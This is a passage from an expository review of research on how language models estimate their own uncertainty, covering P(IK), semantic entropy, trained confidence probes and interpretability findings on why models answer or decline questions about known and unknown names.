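All these beliefs depend on the assumption that the process is known. Suppose a transformer has learned the example with states A and B, and then receives symbols from a process whose states persist only half the time. After one "1", it would still give A a probability of 0.682 at the next step, although the correct probability is now 0.5. The belief state doesn't show that the persistence probability used to calculate it, 0.9, is wrong.

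Training on many different processes relaxes this limit but doesn't remove it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*) trained recurrent networks on short tasks whose hidden parameters changed every time, such as predicting the tosses of a new bent coin. The networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian observers, and the ideal observer's record could largely be mapped onto the network's memory and back. The mapping alone is weak evidence, however, because in some tasks even untrained networks had memories that mapped well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own pattern. The trained networks learned about an unknown coin, but only by relying on the range of coins used in training.

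Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, say that such agents act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". They borrow the economists' distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity, where they are not. To address this, they give the agent an ensemble's predictions and let it learn from experience how to respond when those predictions differ.

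### Ambiguous questions and gaps in knowledge

A language model may be unable to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge, in which case it should look the answer up, or because the question has no single answer, in which case it should ask the user for clarification. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models can tell these cases apart, using more than 3,500 questions. Each model had to answer the question, say "data uncertain" if it was ambiguous or incomplete, or say "model uncertain" if it was clear but beyond the model's abilities. The study assessed each model's use of "model uncertain" on the answerable questions that model failed.

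The scores below are F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of relevant questions that receive a label with the share of the label's uses that are correct, here adjusted for the different numbers of questions. The first row is a calculated baseline for a model that never answers and always says "data uncertain".

| Model | Knowledge: data uncertain | Knowledge: model uncertain | Reasoning: data uncertain | Reasoning: model uncertain |
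|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "data uncertain" | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models handle data uncertainty reasonably well and model uncertainty poorly. The baseline casts doubt on the first finding, because a model can score near 70% with hardly any ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 clearly have some of this ability, especially on mathematics. But their results on knowledge questions may partly reflect wording, because the unanswerable questions come from SelfAware and the answerable ones from other datasets. All 18 models date from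 2025 or earlier.

Models made errors in both directions. When asked which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008, they often called the question vague, although it has a definite answer they didn't know. When given a word problem about chocolate that lacked a necessary quantity, they often introduced symbols for the unknowns and then attributed the failure to their own limits.

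The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, never correctly used the label "model uncertain" on the mathematics problems it failed. Ren and colleagues suspect that such training strengthens the model's assumption that a solution exists, so when it finds none, it attributes its failure to the question. The score can't confirm this, because a confident wrong answer lowers it as much as the wrong label does.

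Training can improve the labelling. Ren and colleagues rewarded two small models with +1 for a correct answer or label, 0 for saying "model uncertain" where another response was correct, and −1 for anything else. The training used 5,000 mathematics problems, some rewritten to be extremely difficult or to lack a necessary condition. On reasoning questions, the "model uncertain" score of Qwen3-4B rose from 23.3% to 53.5% with no loss of accuracy. On knowledge questions, which the training did not include, it rose only from 7.6% to 20.7%.

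## Language models trained to predict whether they will be right

Ren and colleagues trained models to choose the label "model uncertain" for questions beyond their abilities. Four years earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had trained language models to give a probability of being right, which is more informative than a label. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they studied four models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, nearly always without post-training. These models are weak by the standards of 2026, but researchers still build on both estimates the study proposed.

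### Judging an answer

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities, even on a set of deliberately misleading questions. But accuracy and calibration both fell when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. To choose that option, a model has to judge each answer on its own instead of only comparing the answers with one another.

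For open questions, the experimenters sampled an answer from the model, placed it under the question in a new prompt, and asked the model whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". With one fixed prompt for all tasks, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated, although it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding 20 solved examples from the same task made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved its AUROC less.

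Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging answers from smaller models. This is probably because a model's own mistakes are answers it already rated as plausible enough to give.

P(True) improved on short-answer questions when the prompt also included other answers the model had sampled. In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the model must judge the answer James Monroe after seeing five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model can see from the list that it gave Monroe only once in five attempts, so some of the improvement may come from evidence about its own consistency.

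### Judging a question

The study's other estimate is P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. To train the model to estimate this, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 copies labelled "I don't know" into the training set. They added a small output unit to the model and trained both together on these labels using cross-entropy, which is lowest for this question when the output is about 67%.

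Under this definition, a lucky guess sometimes counts as knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked at random, an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

The experimenters trained one version of P(IK) only on trivia questions and another on four kinds of task. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model on new questions. Neither version's training included any of the school mathematics problems.

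| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some ability to rank questions carried over from trivia to every other task, but calibration mostly did not. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked questions very well, yet its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was 0.194. Training on all four tasks reduced this to 0.042. On the missing-word task, the trivia version gave nearly every question a low probability, whether or not the model could answer it.

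P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without background material. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On school mathematics problems, P(IK) rose as the prompt included more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions raised it less, and solutions to unrelated problems lowered it.

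None of this shows that P(IK) reflects what the particular model knows. Some questions are hard for almost any model, and a classifier that recognised them would do well without any self-knowledge. To test for self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same design, A and B, on different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone got right, but only by five to seven percentage points.

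They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.872, and A predicted B's with 0.846. Both models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. If models had the kind of privileged access to their own knowledge that Steyvers and Peters attribute to people, one would expect them to have a larger advantage in predicting their own successes. P(IK) mostly measured how hard a question is for models of this kind.

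### What post-training does to calibration

These models became well calibrated through training to predict text, and post-training can damage that calibration. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested versions of their models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the answers people prefer more likely. The probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but using the same temperature of 2.5 on three different tests largely corrected them. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

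OpenAI found a similar problem when it developed GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the company's finding that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. The paper attributes this to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. The paper also reports that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This is a problem for any method like P(True), in which a model judges what it has just written.

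*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the original, one fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The first two were better calibrated than the third. This may be because imitation training still uses cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities, while preference optimisation does not reward them. But a comparison within one family of models can't prove that this is the reason.

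This comparison measured calibration over the meaning of answers, not their wording. If 70% of a well-calibrated model's sampled answers to a question mean the same thing, that answer should be right about 70% of the time. Even untuned models with a billion parameters or fewer came very close to this standard.

### Entropy over meanings

Counting meanings rather than texts solves a problem that Kadavath and colleagues had run into. They expected a model that knows an answer to give it repeatedly, and a model that doesn't to give many different answers, so they sampled 200 answers per question and calculated the entropy of the texts. Low entropy went with right answers on trivia. On programming tasks, entropy became a worse guide as models got larger, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

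Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate the entropy over meanings. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A language model can do this by checking whether each of two answers follows from the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

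Suppose someone asks a model ten times which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. Six answers name Paris, three name London and one names Athens, all in different words. The semantic entropy is:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. If all ten answers had named Paris, the entropy would be 0, and if they had named ten different cities, it would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 in every case, even when all ten answers name Paris.

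According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than confidence measures based on individual tokens. Accuracy also rose when a model answered only selected questions. Semantic entropy needs no retraining and no list of correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only false answers that are arbitrary, which they call confabulations. A model that wrongly answered "London" ten times out of ten would have a semantic entropy of 0. The measure can also be high when every answer is correct. If the question is to name any city that has hosted the Olympics, ten different correct answers give 2.30 nats.

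Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass through the model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) cites these probes as a sign that a model's internal states can encode uncertainty about meaning before it produces any output. The training labels come from the model's own sampled answers, so nobody has to know which answers are right. For the same reason, even a perfect probe would miss errors that the model makes consistently, such as always answering "London" when that is wrong.

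Chen and colleagues use no training. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately and measure the probability of "Yes" before it writes anything. They then average this probability over layers and token positions, giving the most weight to the last ones. They report that the average ranks questions better than several other measures and is much faster than sampling. But the signal is weak in the smallest of their three models (3.8 billion parameters), where the plain "Yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.65 on trivia and 0.53 on school mathematics. Averaging did not change the trivia figure.

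A model's reply when asked whether it knows an answer may not match what it can do. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, but replied that it did not know when the prompt first asked whether it knew the answer. On another question, it replied that it did not know when asked the question itself, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After fine-tuning, the model behaved consistently in both cases.

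### What trained confidence follows

Semantic entropy measures consistency by design. P(IK) ought to be different, because its training labels depend on whether the answers are right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what a model learns from such labels. They fine-tuned ten open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Microsoft's phi-4, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

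The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets in total. Yax and colleagues tested on whole topics that they had kept out of training. In medicine, for example, they trained on 18 categories and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test was closer to its training data. It contained only easy multiplications, while the training set contained harder multiplications, easy additions and easy subtractions.

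The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so the experimenters could read the probability of each option directly. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency describes how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option is correct:

output consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

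Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.168 nats and ln 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386 ≈ 0.88. If the second option is correct, accuracy is 0.01. The table shows other cases.

| Probabilities | Correct option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | First | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Second | 0.01 | 0.88 |
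| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | First | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Any | 0.25 | 0 |

A confidence score that followed accuracy would be very different in the first two rows. A score that followed consistency would be the same.

For each model, Yax and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations after the last layer, together with small adapters that modify the network's computation, to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. Before training, they asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. Across models and datasets, these percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73.

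This comparison exaggerates the effect of training because it sets written percentages against a probe. Yax and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an untrained probe would have produced arbitrary numbers. The written percentages were also at a disadvantage because all the models received the questions as plain text, without the chat format that the instruction-tuned ones had learned to expect. With that format, the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence might have been better. What a model writes can also differ from what a probe finds for other reasons.

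On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions that the model almost always got right, lower on those in between, and high again on many that it almost always got wrong, forming a U when plotted against accuracy. Confidence never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although the model's accuracy was far below that on many questions.

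A probe that could detect only consistency would behave in much the same way. Suppose the model gives one option a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 questions, and that option is correct on 80 of them. The average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78. If the probe can't tell the questions apart, it minimizes squared error by predicting 0.78 for all of them. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they don't identify the 20 confident mistakes. On questions where the model's probabilities are even, the best prediction is 0.25, and training pushes the probe lower only if the model does worse than chance.

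On arithmetic with four options, by contrast, the same model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Averaged over all ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than the correlation with consistency on the arithmetic datasets and 0.12 lower on the others.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the similarity between training and test questions, not from anything about arithmetic, so they tested every trained model on all five datasets. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the academic and medical questions. If models were trained on academic or medical questions, their predictions followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic.

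The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The researchers used a separate model to give questions with similar content similar vectors, then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 nearest training questions. The farther a question was from those training questions, the closer the trained confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

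The order in which the models learned fits this account. On academic and medical questions, their confidence began to track consistency early in training, on both the training topics and the test topics. With more training, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on the test topics. The models had learned how well they did on particular questions rather than a general way to detect their mistakes.

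A probe on the last layer might pick up consistency simply because the network computes the probabilities of the options from that layer. To rule this out, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a probe in the middle of the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions, and on arithmetic the advantage of accuracy over consistency shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. The first half of the network is therefore enough to predict how concentrated the final probabilities will be. But the adapters were trained for this purpose too, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model has this information in its middle layers.

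The correlations also don't show whether trained confidence contains information about mistakes beyond what output consistency provides. Accuracy depends on the answer key as well as the model, while consistency depends only on the model, so even a useful but imperfect predictor of accuracy could correlate more strongly with consistency. Settling this would require comparing questions with equal consistency and checking whether confidence is lower when the answer is wrong.

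### Is consistency a form of self-knowledge?

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency first-person metacognition, because the model reads out a property of its own state. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person metacognition. An observer who had watched the model answer thousands of arithmetic problems could also predict which new ones it would get right. P(IK) in the 2022 study fits third-person metacognition quite well, given how closely models A and B could predict each other's successes.

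They defend consistency by arguing that a model has access only to what it has learned, not to the truth. Training text contains errors, and a model may hold a false belief learned from it as firmly as a true one. If both produce the same internal signal, training on that signal could not separate them on an unfamiliar topic. The best available evidence of whether an answer is right would then be how consistently the model gives it.

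Similarly, a person who is certain of a wrong date doesn't notice that anything is wrong. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian (2021) in which people's confidence in perceptual judgements followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. The comparison is loose, because that experiment defined self-consistency as the probability that a person would give the same answer again, not as how concentrated a distribution is.

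Consistency tracking seems to be a limited kind of self-knowledge. A model that can predict how consistent its answers will be has information about them before it answers, on any topic. This is useful because many errors occur on questions where the model's answers vary. But "knowing what one knows" normally implies that what is known is true, and consistency can't establish that. Consistency tracking misses some of the most harmful errors, such as confident answers that rest on a learned association instead of a fact.

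The study shows only that information about a model's consistency can be read out after training, not that the original model uses it. The adapters made the networks unable to answer questions, so the network that estimates confidence is not the one that gives the answer.

The results may not extend to the strongest models. All ten models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, stored at reduced precision so that each would fit on a single graphics processor. They also answered immediately, without reasoning at length. A model that reasons at length can try more than one approach to a question and may find that the results conflict, which would make some consistent errors inconsistent. Yax and colleagues suggest testing reasoning tasks, open-ended answers and larger models next.

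### Training an estimator when the model rarely errs

Such estimators are also harder to train for stronger models, because a probe can learn to recognise mistakes only from training data that contain them. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) describes how quickly suitable questions run out. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions designed to stay difficult, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

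Suppose a model answers 95% of the training questions correctly. A probe that outputs 95% for every question would be perfectly calibrated on those questions. If users then ask harder questions and the model answers 40% of them correctly, the probe would be overconfident by 55 percentage points.

Hager and colleagues create the missing errors by making the model worse at easy questions. One method applies dropout to the attention layers, which adds noise. The other, unlearning, trains the model to make its usual answers to a set of easy science questions less likely. They keep the changes from unlearning small so that the model's activations still resemble those of the original. They then train a probe on the weakened model's activations and attach it to the original model.

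Choosing how much to weaken the model is difficult without hard questions to check the result on. Hager and colleagues choose the setting at which the probe's predictions on easy questions vary most. A wide range suggests that the probe has learned to detect different degrees of uncertainty, instead of giving nearly the same confidence to every question.

The experiments used three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The training set had 1,000 easy questions, and each model answered over 90% of them correctly. The harder tests used graduate-level science questions and the scientific part of MMLU-Pro. Probes trained on weakened models were notably better calibrated on hard questions than a probe trained on the original model, and only slightly worse on easy ones. The original model's probe had a few real errors to learn from, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be with a model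 that never erred.

The successful transfer suggests that artificial and real uncertainty look somewhat alike in the activations, but the probes may not detect confident mistakes. Dropout and unlearning both aim to make the model's predictions less certain, so a probe could do well by learning to recognise when probabilities are spread out. If Yax and colleagues are right about what carries over to unfamiliar questions, much of what the probe learns is probably to recognise this spread.

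## How a language model recognises a name it knows

Many chat models decline some questions without having a separate estimator of their own accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. Asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises and says it can't find a definite record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Researchers call such fluent inventions hallucinations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, point out that training on text rewards the guess because the name of some sport is a likely continuation. Post-training has to stop the guess for Batkin without stopping the answer for Jordan, which requires some internal difference in how the model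 handles the two names.

### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers found this difference with sparse autoencoders. The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret because each one usually varies with many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then multiplies each non-zero number by a fixed direction and adds up the results. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original vector while keeping the number of non-zero entries small. The autoencoder in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, describes each vector of 2,048 numbers with 50 of 32,768 possible entries. Researchers call these entries features, and they label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active, meaning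 above zero. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers don't specify which distinctions it should find.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied existing autoencoders to Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name.

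Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that work for names in general, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma, one feature was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The labels were imperfect, since a model can guess facts about a name it doesn't know, but a further test did not depend on the model's answers. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names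 less often.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction *d* to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn:

new activations = old activations + α*d*

The chat version of the smaller Gemma already declined to answer some questions about unknown names. With the "unknown" feature turned up, it declined almost every time, and it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

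These changes were large, with α about twice the length of the activation vector, so they could have disturbed the model in ways that never occur naturally. A second intervention avoids this problem by altering the model's weights so that no component can write in the "unknown" direction. This made refusals much rarer. The larger Gemma and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

The autoencoders were trained on Gemma models that had not been post-trained, but their features also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that a model learns to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names while learning to predict text, and that post-training links this distinction to refusing.

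The features also affect whether the model looks up facts. In later layers, some attention heads copy facts from the position of the name to the end of the question. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and turning up the "known" feature increased it.

### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues traced a matching mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the MLPs, and calculated which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing the features in Claude itself. For questions about people, the circuit works roughly as follows:

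1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which raise the "can't answer" features further.
3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model gives an answer.

In the questions about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan, the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. The "can't answer" features outweigh these for Batkin, but they are weak or inactive for Jordan, and the model answers "Basketball". The model therefore declines by default, and answers when a familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features.

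When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, although one would expect it to be, given the circuit. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal values. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes. The experiments are good evidence that such a circuit exists, but they don't show how often it determines whether Claude answers.

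Some models appear to lack the default of declining to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compares how a panel of language models responds to names with different levels of recognition. The share of models answering "unknown" was high for obscure names and close to zero for the most widely recognised. One group of models, however, always produced a confident biography, even if it described the wrong person. Those models may still distinguish familiar names internally, but if they do, the distinction does not lead them to decline.

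### Familiarity without the fact

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher in their own group, it declined.

The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. For Karpathy, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Turning the "known answer" features down far enough made Claude decline the Karpathy question, and turning them up in the Batson question made it invent an answer. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off Claude's default of declining, although Claude did not have the fact it needed. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper from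 his field was a plausible guess.

These features mainly represent familiarity with a name. Familiarity is a useful proxy for whether the model knows the answer, because a name that appears often in the training data usually appears with many facts about its bearer. But a model might know every team a player has joined and not know where his mother was born. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of the model's knowledge, or only a plausible guess about what it is likely to know. The experiments by Ferrando and colleagues can't settle this either, because the researchers counted a name as known if the model got two facts about it right, even if it got others wrong.

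Familiarity with a name also had little influence on the smaller Gemma's answers about whether it knew that name. Ferrando and colleagues asked it questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the two features moved its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

A feature that favours "I don't know" can be active for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A 2025 post in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a model that gave the square root of 27 correctly by default. When its instructions cast it as a preschool student, it avoided the question and suggested playing with blocks. The role had made an "I don't know" feature more active.

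### Errors that resemble recall

If a familiar name is enough to switch off the default, errors about well-known subjects should be the hardest to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and compared the completions with Wikidata.

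Cheang and colleagues divided the wrong answers into two kinds. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text, so a model may give his birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu. The researchers call this an associated hallucination because it comes from a learned link with the subject. If a model has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the error is unassociated.

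To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its mistakes were associated. The share was much higher for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated. Among those with the most, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten mistakes were associated.

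Inside the models, associated errors looked much like correct answers. In late layers of Llama, activations at the last token varied widely among correct answers and equally among associated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in each group (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). Unassociated errors remained more alike, at about 0.5, probably because little information about the subject had reached that position. Associated errors also had low entropy, like correct answers. This is what one would expect if associated errors were a source of the confident mistakes that semantic entropy and trained confidence tend to miss.

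The researchers then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested the detectors on 200 of each. The table shows the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
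| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Wikipedia page views, which contain no information about the model, detected Llama's unassociated errors nearly as well as its activations did. Much of the probe's success on these errors may therefore come from recognising obscure subjects. That success is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the probe has found an internal representation of the model's own ignorance.

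Training a model to decline had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. It then declined 82% of new questions of the first kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That was no higher than the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind only to 33%.

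Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Correct answers and associated errors resemble each other partly because of the method, since the associated errors were selected for depending strongly on the subject's name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results. As independent support, they report that corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors similarly. This support is only partly independent, because an answer that depends on attention to a name will usually change when the name's activations are corrupted.

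The detection results are harder to attribute to how the errors were selected. Selecting errors by their dependence on the name did not prevent a probe from finding some other sign that they were false, but the probes found only a weak one, with an AUROC of 0.69. That is still clearly better than guessing, so "mainly" is the right word, and more training examples might reveal a stronger sign. The experiments covered only short factual completions by two fairly small models, neither of which reasons before answering.

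### Certain and wrong, despite knowing the answer

A related error may occur because the model never learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer. They first selected trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all six attempts, one using its most probable answer and five using random sampling. They then put the same questions in two new settings. In one, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, Alice asks Bob questions for a test, and the text describes Alice as the smarter of the two. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

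The researchers measured certainty on these answers in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the certain side of the threshold. Post-training made errors more certain. About 20% of the original Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, and sometimes slightly more certain.

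These high-certainty errors recurred on the same questions across the two settings more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions that produced such errors in both settings by the number that did so in at least one. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, the result was 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

In the Alice and Bob setting, however, the model could be certain about what Bob would say without being certain about the fact. A language model continues a text, and a weak student in a story might well give a wrong answer. Similarly, the model in the role of a preschool student avoided a sum it could do. This explanation fits the child setting less well, because there the child asks the question and the model answers it. In either case, high certainty measured within one prompt does not show that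 the answer is the best the model can give. Asking the question again plainly would expose these particular errors, because the researchers selected questions that the model answers correctly when asked that way.

### Which errors a detector can find

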